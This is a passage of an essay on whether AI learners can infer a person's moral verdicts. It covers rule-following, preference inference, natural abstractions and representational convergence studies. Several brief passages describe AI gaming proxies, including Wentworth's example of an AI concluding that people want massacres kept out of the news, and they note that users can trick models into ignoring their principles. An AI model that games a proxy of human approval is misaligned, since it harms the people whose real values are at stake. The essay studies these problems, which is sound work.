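A compact hyperplan that fits Joe is easy to find. In the toy world, we can take whatever describes his existing verdicts and add "everywhere else, permit the act", which lengthens the description very little. We could equally well add "everywhere else, forbid the act", extend the no-pain rule to the circumstances he has never considered, or reverse the rule there. Since a compact completion always exists, its existence is no evidence that Joe is committed to it. Wild completions are far more numerous. Of the 2^524,288 ways to fill in the unfamiliar half of the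 toy world, at most 2^1,001 have descriptions of 1,000 bits or fewer.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a famous argument that crediting Joe with the simplest completion is harder to justify than it may seem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. When asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quaddition*, which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If so, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with her past use. All her earlier sums fit addition and quaddition equally well.

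She might protest that she was always disposed to answer 125. The sceptic can then redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition for all numbers small enough that she is disposed to add them, and gives 5 beyond that point. There must be such a point, because nobody could read out a number with a trillion digits in one lifetime. Kripke also rejects the reply that addition is the simpler hypothesis. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic is asking what fact about her the hypotheses are supposed to describe.

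We can construct a "quaddition" for verdicts. Suppose one hyperplan permits painless acts in every circumstance. Another does so only in circumstances whose descriptions Joe could read within his lifetime, and permits only painful acts in the others. Every disposition Joe has fits both. Because the two hyperplans agree about every verdict he will ever give, a learner can predict Joe without knowing which hyperplan is his, but she can't work out which it is from his verdicts, however many he gives.

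In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (2009), Gibbard answers Kripke's puzzle by arguing that claims about meaning are normative. If we claim that a person means addition by "+", we are claiming something about how she ought to answer, so she can get a sum wrong and still mean addition. On Gibbard's theory, a judgement about what someone ought to do is a kind of plan. Interpreting her therefore means planning how to use "+" for the hypothetical case of being her, with all her dispositions. Her dispositions are relevant to which interpretation is right, just as rain is relevant to whether one should take an umbrella, but facts about them don't settle the matter by themselves.

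Toppinen (2014), in *Review of Allan Gibbard's Meaning and Normativity*, describes a case from Gibbard's later book. A learner gives correct sums for numbers up to 50 and random answers beyond that, and everyone around her uses "+" for quaddition. Jerry concludes from the learner's own dispositions and from simplicity that she means addition, while Tyler concludes from her community's usage that she means quaddition. They agree about all the facts of her behaviour, but according to Gibbard they disagree about what she ought to say when someone asks for 57 + 68.

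One can accept that the facts don't settle the question here without accepting that norms do. Hill (2013), in a review of *Meaning and Normativity*, considers Gibbard's example of Isaac Newton's word "mass". Relativity theory recognises two quantities that each fit part of what Newton said about mass, and Gibbard thinks choosing between them requires a normative judgement. Hill replies that the ordinary concept of reference might be factual but too vague to decide the case.

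The same two options apply to Joe's hyperplan. If Gibbard's approach extends to plans, then to learn how Joe's plan continues, a learner has to ask how to go on if she were Joe, and she will answer partly from her own norms. If Hill's alternative is right, several continuations may be equally good and there is nothing more to find out. More examples of the kind Joe can provide would not help the learner in either case.

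### Preferences and mistakes

So far we have taken Joe's verdicts at face value, but people make mistakes, and a learner who wants to know what somebody really permits has to discount those mistakes. Simplicity is not enough for this either, as Mindermann and Armstrong argued for inverse reinforcement learning in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018).

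In Mindermann and Armstrong's framework, a policy π specifies what a person does in every possible state. A reward function R, with scores between −1 and 1, represents what she wants. A planner *p* is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it captures all her reasoning, including her biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, R) fits her if *p*(R) = π. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they assume that the learner already knows all of π.

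Without further assumptions, the learner can't rule out a single reward function, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and returns π. Knowing π doesn't even let an AI acting on the person's behalf limit the possible damage. Whatever the AI does, its result will fall short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that fits π.

The usual remedy is to prefer simple hypotheses, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Mindermann and Armstrong show that three absurd pairs are then among the simplest that fit:

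- a planner that returns π whatever the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

The proof starts with the simplest pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π, and a few more lines of code turn π into any of the three absurd pairs, so each of them is at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. A similar argument applies to the true pair, *p* and R. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p* applied to −R gives the same policy as *p* applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. So if a person wants R, the hypothesis that she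 wants the exact opposite fits her behaviour perfectly and is about equally simple.

Suppose that Joe chooses painless acts in dry weather and painful ones in the rain. At least four accounts fit everything he does:

| What Joe wants | When he goes wrong |
|---|---|
| To avoid pain | In the rain, when he does the opposite of what he wants |
| To avoid pain when it is dry and cause it when it rains | Never |
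| To cause pain | In dry weather, when he does the opposite of what he wants |
| Nothing | Never, since he has no aim to miss |

Each account takes one line, but they would lead someone who wanted to help Joe to do very different things. More observation would not help, because the learner has already seen everything. This differs from two ambiguities that researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward changes nothing that matters, and if a person never makes mistakes, a learner can narrow down her rewards by watching her in many different environments.

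The proof establishes a near tie, which is less than the paper's title may suggest. If the shortest description of Joe's behaviour refers to his wants and his mistakes, the sensible account of him is among the simplest too. Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that for real people the sensible account is considerably longer than the absurd ones. They point out that it would have to include the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and that how people assess their own values depends on the order of questions. They conclude that any account would contain information about who was judging. The conjecture seems plausible, but they acknowledge that their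 argument is mostly qualitative.

Even a near tie in complexity is a problem. The standard way of favouring simple hypotheses halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits makes one account initially about a million times more likely than another. Which account it favours depends on the programming language, and no observation of Joe can show which language to use.

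The construction also works if the learner hears Joe's verdicts but never sees his actions. We replace what Joe wants with what he really permits, and what he does with what he says is okay. One hypothesis is that he reports his plan accurately, and another is that he permits exactly what he says he forbids. Nobody would take the second hypothesis seriously, but a learner who used only Joe's verdicts and a preference for simplicity would have no good reason to reject it.

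Verdicts can still be predicted, because all the rival accounts agree about what Joe will say. The theorem matters for a learner who wants to learn the verdict property of the plan Joe would stand by, with his slips removed. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that she needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody has acted irrationally.

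An assumption of this kind can be as short as "Joe's considered verdicts are usually right about what he permits", which is enough to rule out the hypothesis that he always reports the reverse. Mindermann and Armstrong describe earlier work in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead. The inference is possible because the researchers assume in advance what form the biases take. A common assumption is that people choose better options more often and err at random, but it can mislead a learner when people repeatedly make the same mistake.

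### Have language models already learned the list?

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4 was evidence that human values are easier to specify than MIRI's researchers had suggested. Anyone could describe an outcome to the model and ask whether it was good, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching the reliability of an average person's. He argued that the model came close to being a usable function from outcomes to values, which MIRI's researchers had often described as hard to obtain, though he did not claim that it was motivated by those values. On his view, the complexity of value shows only that an AI must learn values from data, which was already happening.

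Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thinks complexity matters because it makes it harder to give an AI the right *preferences*. Another reply in the same discussion was that "reality bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. Training corrects an AI when false beliefs lead it to make bad predictions, but an AI that doesn't value human welfare can predict the stars as well as one that does. A critic answered that trainers can penalise bad conduct as directly as they penalise false statements.

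This dispute is mostly about motivation. The two sides hardly disagree about learnability, since both accept that a sufficiently capable learner can predict a great many human verdicts. When a learner's task is to predict verdicts, its errors about values are factual errors, which can be corrected wherever there are labels.

The success of language models is also compatible with the thesis that values are complex. One participant summarized Barnett's view as the claim that a very short message, an instruction to ask GPT what is good, now points to human values. Someone replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short. Both instructions are short because the complexity is in the model or person being asked. A model with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 260 times as much space as the human genome. An unknown share of that space encodes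 values, so the model's good answers alone don't show that values would fit into a small space.

Such a model does shorten the description that someone still has to provide. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) explains that programmers once had to define a word like "happiness" in terms that a computer could already process, which nobody knew how to do. A language model learns the word from its use in a vast amount of text. Developers can then shape the model's conduct with principles in plain English. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, the model generates its own training examples, guided by a written list of such principles. Frankena's 600 characters would mean little to a learner whose inputs describe atoms, but a great deal to one trained on that much text. The article calls the problem tractable rather than solved because users can still trick models into ignoring their principles,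 and models sometimes go wrong without being tricked.

This is the best reply to anyone who infers from the complexity of human values that models can't learn them. But text from millions of people mixes the verdicts of many planners, as in the sample that combined Andy's verdicts with Greta's, and predicting a typical answer is easier than predicting a particular person's. Participants in the debate also use "human values" to mean either the verdicts people would give if asked now or the verdicts they would endorse after ideal reflection. Models have plenty of evidence about the first. They have no labels for the second, or for circumstances that nobody has ever considered, so their answers there depend on how they happen to extend the patterns they have found. If models with different designs and training extended those patterns in the same way, that would be a reason to think that something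 besides the labels was guiding them.

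## Would different learners converge on the same moral feature?

Suppose two learners both fit every verdict Joe has given, and we ask them about a thousand cases he has never considered. Joe's verdicts alone give us no reason to expect the learners to agree, since a vast number of hyperplans fit what he has said. If they agree anyway, something else must explain it. It could be a shared design or shared training data, but it could also be a structure in the world that any good learner would pick up.

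John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, thinks that the world does have such structure. His natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims, which he separates in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021):

1. For most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of it.
2. Many different kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries.
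3. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

One of Wentworth's examples is a sled on a slope. Its speed could in principle depend on billions of variables, including the phase of the moon, but experimenters who control about a dozen of them get a consistent speed. He thinks this happens because noise wipes out most details before they can affect anything distant. After balls have bounced around in a box for long enough, their starting positions no longer help predict anything, and only quantities that never change, such as their number and total energy, remain useful.

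One of these claims can be true of a concept when the others are not. For example, people use the concept "okay to do", but another kind of learner might predict human behaviour very well without having any single concept that matches it.

### Natural latents

The most precise version of the idea comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. A latent variable is something that a learner infers and doesn't observe directly. Take two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ is natural over them if it meets two conditions:

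- Mediation: once we know Λ, neither part gives us any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting both conditions. We can measure it at either end of the container, and once we know it, the positions of the molecules at one end don't help us predict their positions at the other.

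Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines every variable that meets the redundancy condition. Intuitively, a mediator has to carry all the information the two parts share. Anything we can learn from each part alone is shared information, so the mediator must contain it. The theorem also holds approximately, with the errors measured in bits.

The worked example is a coin of unknown bias. Carol regards every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often (the median result), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. If she knew the bias, the first batch would give her no further information about the second, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. The majority result nearly meets the redundancy condition. The two batches have different majorities only about 2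 per cent of the time, nearly always because the bias is close to one half. Seeing one batch reduces Carol's uncertainty about the majority in the other from 1 bit to 0.058 bits on average. By the theorem, the bias then determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits (2 × 0.058).

The majority is not a natural latent, because it leaves out some of the information the batches share. If the first batch has 900 heads and 100 tails, Carol should expect far more heads in the second than if the first has 510 heads and 490 tails. The bias comes closer to meeting both conditions together, since it can be estimated from either batch to within about three percentage points.

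The theorem applies across learners. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent variable that accounts for the connection between the two variables. If Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. No other kind of latent variable gives her this guarantee, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, and Alice's must be recoverable from each.

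The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions. Our question is whether Joe's two learners would make the same predictions about cases he hasn't considered, and the theorem can't show that they would. If they do, it can show that some of the concepts behind their predictions translate into one another.

### Does a verdict property meet the conditions?

We can test the conditions on the toy world by splitting its table of verdicts into a dry half and a rainy half. Suppose the learners know only that the planner uses some conjunction of features other than rain. They can work out which conjunction it is from either half alone, and once they know it, seeing one half gives them no further information about the other. The rule is therefore a natural latent over the two halves. Under the coin-toss plan, the dry half contains no information about the rainy half, so there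 is nothing for a natural latent to capture. So far, the conditions correctly separate the learnable plan from the unlearnable one.

Different learners do not always converge on the same feature. One counterexample is the planner who generates her list from a secret key. Either half of her table is enough in principle to fix the key, and the key fixes both halves, so the key is a natural latent. But Bob might have memorised the dry half and use that as his latent variable. The theorem then guarantees that Alice's key is a function of what Bob knows, but he has no feasible way to compute it.

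Suppose somebody prints the coin-toss plan as a list and puts a copy in every library. A learner can recover the whole list from any one library, and once she knows the list, one library's copy doesn't help her predict the misprints in another's. The list is now nearly a natural latent over the libraries, even though it is completely gerrymandered. Many different learners would converge on it, but only by copying it, so none of them could fill in a page that was missing from every copy.

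Redundancy therefore doesn't imply that a summary is short. This was a weak point in the early theory. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner formally proved several of Wentworth's results and criticised the agenda's progress, its relevance to alignment and its methods. They argued that several key claims lacked theoretical support. They also doubted that his theoretical approach was a good way to find out whether different systems converge, since there had been no major empirical test almost two years after he announced the project. Wentworth largely accepted the complaint about support. He had assumed, based on intuitions from physics, that the kind of constraint his theorems describe would be low-dimensional in practice, and he now thought that this was arguably false in general. The 2025 paper answers some of the criticism, because its theorems are simple and tolerate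 approximation, but it contains no theorem that natural latents are small.

In real life, when someone betrays a friend, we can tell that people disapprove from the friend's anger, the neighbours' gossip or newspaper advice columns. So "people here disapprove of this" comes close to meeting the redundancy condition. It probably fails the mediation condition, because the anger and the gossip both also carry information about who was involved and how much harm was done. In this respect approval is like Carol's majority result. By the theorem, any learner who can fully account for how these reactions are connected must include the information about approval somewhere in her account.

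This is a good reason to expect many learners to pick up what people approve of, but a much weaker reason to expect them to pick up what a particular planner permits. A vegetarian might live in a town where nearly everyone eats meat. The school menus, recipe books and dinner conversations all carry the same information about the town's verdicts, and none about hers. A learner who closely studied the traces she leaves, such as her shopping and letters, could find what they have in common, but one who took in everything written in the town would find very little about her.

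Suppose that she agrees with the town in 97 per cent of the cases that arise. A learner who adopted the town's verdicts would beat our 95 per cent accuracy target but would be wrong in every case where she dissents. A thousand learners could converge on the town's verdicts and all make the same mistakes about her, so their agreement with one another would not be evidence that they had found her hyperplan.

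### Values, and the things that people value

Wentworth applied his idea to values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, but finding the trees in it would be hard. Yet neural networks often have a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" summarises the information one tree gives about distant trees. Trees are messy products of evolution and can still be represented simply, so learners might also find a simple way to represent human values, despite their complexity. He suggested that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70 per cent chance that many kinds of system trained to make predictions would learn a simple representation of human values.

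Wentworth was much less hopeful that an AI trained on people's judgements would use that representation. He put the chance of this at 10 to 20 per cent if the representation existed, and at about 10 per cent overall. Any data about what people want are only a proxy for it. If the data are good enough, a learner does better by modelling how people produced the data, mistakes included, but data that are too noisy don't point to human values at all. He hoped for data between these extremes, and admitted that there may be none.

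Similarly, if several powerful learners converged on either what Joe permits or what he says when asked, we should expect them to converge on what he says, because that fits the examples better wherever the two differ.

Wentworth later wrote that the essay had failed to make an important distinction between the inputs to human values and the values themselves. By then he was at least 85 per cent confident that the *inputs* are natural abstractions, but agnostic about whether the values are.

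*The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why the inputs are a puzzle. People care about things that they infer and never observe. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, although she will never find out and nothing she does will depend on it. Merely believing that the friend is happy would not fulfill her wish. Her wish is about "my friend" and "happy", which are latent variables in her picture of the world. It is not about the positions of molecules, since people had such wishes long before anyone knew what molecules were. The pointers problem is to say what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in another learner's picture of it. Sometimes they correspond to nothing, as when a person cares about the happiness of ghosts.

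A learner can easily learn the wrong thing from verdicts. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds by looking at pictures of them. People rank a world low if they notice a mass grave in a news photograph, but they can't mark down a world for a massacre that the pictures don't show. The AI may conclude that people want massacres to be kept out of the news.

If "pain", "promise" and "person" are natural abstractions, meaning summaries that any good learner finds, then a learner and a planner can use them to refer to the same things, and the planner's rule might be short when stated in those terms. But a shared vocabulary is not enough to predict verdicts. Two learners could agree about all 20 features of the toy world and still be unable to predict the coin-toss plan's next verdict.

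Wentworth has also suggested that something is probably a natural abstraction if people can usually tell what you mean from a few examples, without a definition. He thinks human values obviously pass this quick test. But everyone who takes the test is human, so a pass is poor evidence about other kinds of learner.

More recently, the AI safety researcher known as Davidad argued in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading language models "grokked the natural abstraction of what it means to be Good", and that they no longer merely mirror human values. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes the more modest claim that learners come to share concepts because they face similar pressures, just as sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved very similar bodies from quite different ancestors. On this view,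 the similarity may disappear if the learners' design or training changes.

The modest view seems to fit the moral case better. Developers train leading models on overlapping collections of text and reward them for answers that people like, so we should expect the models to agree about morality whether or not goodness is a natural abstraction. To support Davidad's stronger claim, we would need cases where the good answer differs from the one people approve of and the models give the good one. Somebody would have to decide which answers were good, and for Gibbard that is a normative judgement. Even if Davidad is right, we could not learn what Andy permits from a model's grasp of goodness, since Andy only cares about clasping hands.

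### Do trained networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the best-known version of the idea that networks converge. It holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a position in space, and inputs it treats as similar are close together. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in both. More capable language models shared more of these neighbours with the vision model.

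*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the evidence was an artefact of measurement. Some measures compare the whole arrangement of items and not just the neighbours. Wide networks, which use longer lists of numbers, score higher on these measures even when they have nothing in common. Deep networks also have more layers, so two layers are more likely to match by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions and counting only similarity above the level the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment, a measure of the whole arrangement. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge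 on which items are near which, but not on the distances between them.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even this. Among only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it, and two models can agree simply because the collection contains nothing closer. With a larger collection, a vision model might match a photograph of a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption to another car of the same make. One pair of models shared 13.5 per cent of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items, but 0.8 per cent among 15 million. Pairs that both used images, or both used text, still shared between 35 and 62 per cent in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the upward trend when their ability was measured by reasoning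 tests, though the trend partly continued on older tests of predicting text.

The similarity between image and text models is coarse. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap remained stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, always containing the nearest 1 per cent of items.

The other two studies disagree about how to describe the convergence that remains. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest possible total length of links. The trees of more capable models had more links in common, but this trend faded as the researchers required the lengths to match more closely. They took this to show that models converge on a global structure of relations as well as on local neighbourhoods. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026)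 found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure mostly repeated the old one. It also found that the correction for shuffled data can remove a genuine trend when researchers report only the best-matching pair of layers. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and similarity into one of −0.85. When the layers were fixed in advance, the trend kept its direction. Shi and colleagues therefore regard global convergence as an open question. They attribute at least part of the drop that Koepke and colleagues found to the fact that an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it in a larger collection.

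Two learners who judge a new act by the most similar acts with known verdicts will agree if they pick out the same acts, even if they differ on exactly how similar those acts are. Coarse agreement, such as agreeing that an act is cruel, may be enough if nearly all cruel acts get the same verdict. It is not enough when verdicts depend on small differences, as they do in Kirchin's story about the chocolate. Two learners could both recognise that a case is about being kind to a child and still compare it with different earlier cases. Results on such fine distinctions are encouraging for models of the same kind. When Koepke and colleagues compared six language models on captions of things in the same category, the models' rankings of which captions were most alike had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

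But these models were trained on much of the same text. *an ontology of representations limits of universality* argues that current systems converge on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories". If so, their agreement is little evidence about how a learner with other sources would group human acts. The agreement may still be enough if we only want to predict people, since people wrote the text.

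Two networks can place the same examples close together without this settling what either network represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the Platonic hypothesis with the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose something in an animal's brain responds to horses, and also to cows on dark nights. We could say it represents horses and is sometimes wrong, or that it represents "horse or cow on a dark night" and is never wrong. Likewise, two networks might share a feature that responds to permitted acts. The feature might represent being okay, being popular or being described in warm language, which go together in ordinary cases. The overlap between the networks would be the same whichever of these the feature represented.

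The four studies of convergence used captioned images, with some videos and sound recordings, and none tested moral concepts. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, studied morality but compared 23 language models with people rather than with one another. They averaged each model's internal activity over typical examples of ten moral categories, arranged in five opposing pairs. If a model treats two categories as opposites, their averages should point in opposite directions. This held for sanctity and degradation in all 23 models, but care and harm pointed in broadly the same direction in 18 of them, and so did authority and subversion in 21. Within a category, the correlation between people's judgments of how typical an act was and its closeness to the model's average was never above 0.55.

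The models may therefore resemble one another in ways that they do not resemble people. This may be because acts of care and harm often involve similar subjects, such as illness and injury, so the averages reflect the topic more than the verdict. Several of the 23 models are variants of one another, so we should not count their agreement as 23 independent results. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that moral categories have distinct but related directions inside language models, but this limitation is more severe there because all of its models belong to a single family, OLMo.

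*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the same language model can give different moral judgements when a question is asked in different languages, and that these differences only partly match the values of each language's speakers. This finding is about the models' answers, not their internal representations, so it doesn't rule out a shared moral feature that other influences override. But if these models had all learned one natural abstraction of what is okay and relied on it, translating a question should have made little difference to their answers.

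To test this directly, researchers would give several very different learners the same planner's verdicts and compare their answers about new cases, especially those where the planner disagrees with most people. These studies did not include such a test. Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match, so researchers would have to compare the learners' verdicts themselves.

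## How do people and small models extend moral verdicts to new cases?

Psychologists can run a simpler version of this test on people by showing volunteers a few violations of an unfamiliar rule and asking whether a new act also breaks it. Volunteers answer readily after four examples, and sometimes after one, whereas the formula for conjunctions in the toy world required 500. They need so few partly because they consider only a few rules, and partly because they treat the choice of examples as evidence.

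### Narrow rules and broad ones

May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, uses a game of dice to explain how a choice of examples can be evidence. A friend owns dice with six to ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below six every time. Any of her dice could have produced these rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence if the die had ten sides. If she owns one die of each kind, the chance that she picked the six-sided one is 83 per cent after these rolls, and the chance for the ten-sided one is 0.2 per cent. This is the size principle: when several hypotheses fit the examples, the one that allows the fewest possibilities gains the most from each new example.

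Moral rules can nest in the same way. A child who learns that breaking promises is against the rules may wonder whether she must also stop other people from breaking theirs. Suppose that half of all violations of the broad rule are broken promises and half are failures to stop somebody else. If adults point out violations at random, the broad rule gives each example a one-half chance of being a broken promise, while the narrow rule makes it certain. Each broken promise they point out therefore doubles the odds on the narrow rule:

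odds after *n* examples = odds before × 2ⁿ

If the child starts with even odds, the probability of the narrow rule rises to 67 per cent after one example, 94 per cent after four and 99.9 per cent after ten. A single scolding for failing to stop someone else would rule it out.

The learner in the earlier calculations could not reason like this, because she was given random cases with their verdicts. Both rules forbid breaking a promise, so broken promises would never help her choose between them, and she would have to wait for a case of somebody standing by. The child gets an answer sooner because she counts the adults' silence about standing by as evidence. But adults may mention broken promises only because they are easier to notice than standing by. In that case the child will settle on a rule that is too narrow, and more examples will make her more confident in it.

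On its own, the size principle would also favour gerrymandered rules, because the smallest rule that fits ten forbidden acts is a list of exactly those ten. In the toy world, the no-pain plan forbids 524,288 acts, so the size principle favours the list by a factor of about 10⁴⁷, or 157 bits. A preference for short descriptions can reverse this. Specifying the ten circumstances on the list takes about 178 bits, while picking "no pain" from the 40 possible single-feature requirements takes only about five. If each extra bit halves a rule's initial probability, the no-pain plan ends up more probable than the list by 16 bits, or about 70,000 to one. The size principle can therefore help a learner choose among short rules, but it doesn't explain why she prefers short rules in the first place.

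### What volunteers infer

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, proposed that the size principle, which psychologists already used to explain how people learn words, also explains some of the subtle distinctions in people's moral rules. In their experiments, described in *Learning social rules* (2016), volunteers saw violations of a rule in which somebody's action caused an outcome. They extended the rule to similar actions, but not to cases in which somebody failed to prevent the outcome. They applied the rule to omissions only when the examples included omissions.

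Ayars and Nichols (2017) found in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that people inferred from a single violation that a rule covered only acts. One example should leave considerable doubt if this narrow rule and a broader one start out equally likely, so the volunteers probably leaned towards the narrow rule already. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this leaning comes from a learned "overhypothesis", a generalisation about rules themselves, though it could also be innate. Most rules that people learn prohibit only acts, so they expect the next one to do the same. If nine in ten of the rules someone knows are like this, one example raises the probability of the narrow rule to 95 per cent.

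An overhypothesis also makes a set of rules shorter to describe, because one statement about scope covers most of them and only the exceptions need listing separately. May points out that exceptions are common, since people often wrong one another by leaving debts unpaid, emails unanswered and birthdays forgotten.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle more directly. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants, divided into Hibbles and Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore a ribbon. A video picked out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each "against the rule". The rule might ban ribbons for everyone or only for that group. The size principle favours the narrow ban by 5⁴, or 625, to one if the group makes up 20 per cent of the island's inhabitants, but by only about 2.4 to one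 if it makes up 80 per cent.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Expected from the size principle and even starting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 48% | 29% |

The last column assumes that people consider only these two bans and answer in proportion to their probabilities. The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but much less than the principle implies. Using their own Bayesian model, Partington and colleagues also found that people favoured inclusive rules more than an unbiased learner would. In a second experiment with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took account of the group sizes, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone regardless.

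The adults also disagreed with one another, even though they had the same examples and the rule was a simple one about ribbons. When the violators' group made up 20 per cent of the island, 54 per cent of the interpretable sets of answers applied the rule only to that group, 24 per cent extended it to everybody, including a visitor of a third kind, and the rest fell in between.

*Learning social rules* objects that such cautious inferences make sense for arbitrary rules, and even for laws, but that moral rules should not be arbitrary. Someone who asks what a rule is for can extend it to other cases where the same purpose applies. If the purpose is to prevent an outcome, failing to prevent it may be as bad as causing it. A learner who thinks about purposes could therefore infer a different rule from the same examples, so to predict a planner we would need to know whether she thinks this way.

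*Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025) tested rules with no apparent purpose. In its first experiment, 130 adults chose which of two groups of hostages to save. The groups were equally large, but they appeared as silhouettes inside the spots of two dice. Some learned from feedback that the "correct" choice was the die with more spots, and others that it was the die with fewer. After 30 choices with feedback, they applied the rule to 20 new choices without feedback. But in the second experiment, participants preferred to save more people when the learned rule favored saving fewer.

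People can evidently learn a pointless rule quickly if it is short. But the participants had learned what an experimenter counted as correct, and this did not become a settled part of their own plans. They were much like the anthropologist who can recognise sacrilege without being horrified by it.

### Six weights instead of a list

Many verdicts depend on how much weight a planner gives to different people's welfare. If she had to settle this separately for every person, her plan would need a new number for everyone she might ever meet. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, propose that people work the numbers out from six kinds of relationship: being oneself, being kin, belonging to the same group, being a person at all, having a record of mutual help, and belonging to the same wider community of people who cooperate. The value that person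 *i* puts on the welfare of another person *j* is

αᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wᵢₚ fₚ(i, j)

The term fₚ(i, j) is 1 if relationship *p* holds between *i* and *j* and 0 if it doesn't, wᵢₚ is the weight *i* gives to that relationship, and φᵢⱼ is any other reason *i* has to care about *j*. Describing a society of 20 people takes 120 weights with the principles, compared with 380 numbers without them, one for each person's attitude to each of the others. With the principles, if someone discovers a new cousin, no one else needs a new weight.

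Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated such a society, with two groups of ten and a learner that watched members make 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions. No two decisions were the same, and most were made by the learner's relatives and group. The learner used Bayes' rule to infer everyone's weights, assuming that members of a group have similar ones. It quickly worked out the weights of its kin and its own group but remained very uncertain about the other group. It was also slow to discover which pairs of people had a record of helping each other, because such pairs were rare.

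The simulation shows that a learner can recover a plan with this structure from noisy and lopsided evidence. It can't show that human plans have the structure, because the simulated people chose by weighted principles and the learner was given the form of those principles. If φ is usually small for real people, six weights explain most of their verdicts, but if it is large and varies without any pattern, the learner again needs a separate number for each pair.

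The way people change their minds provides some evidence of how they extend verdicts. May thinks an important cause of the rapid change in American attitudes to gay people was that people discovered that a child, friend or colleague they loved was gay. Many then came to accept gay people in general. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues model a similar process, in which the learner adjusts its weights to fit its feelings about one person and then applies the new weights to others like that person. Someone whose plan was a list of unrelated entries could have changed the entry for her daughter and left the rest alone. No doubt some people did that, but the wider change suggests that many of these verdicts depended on a common term.

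### Killing, letting die and a small network

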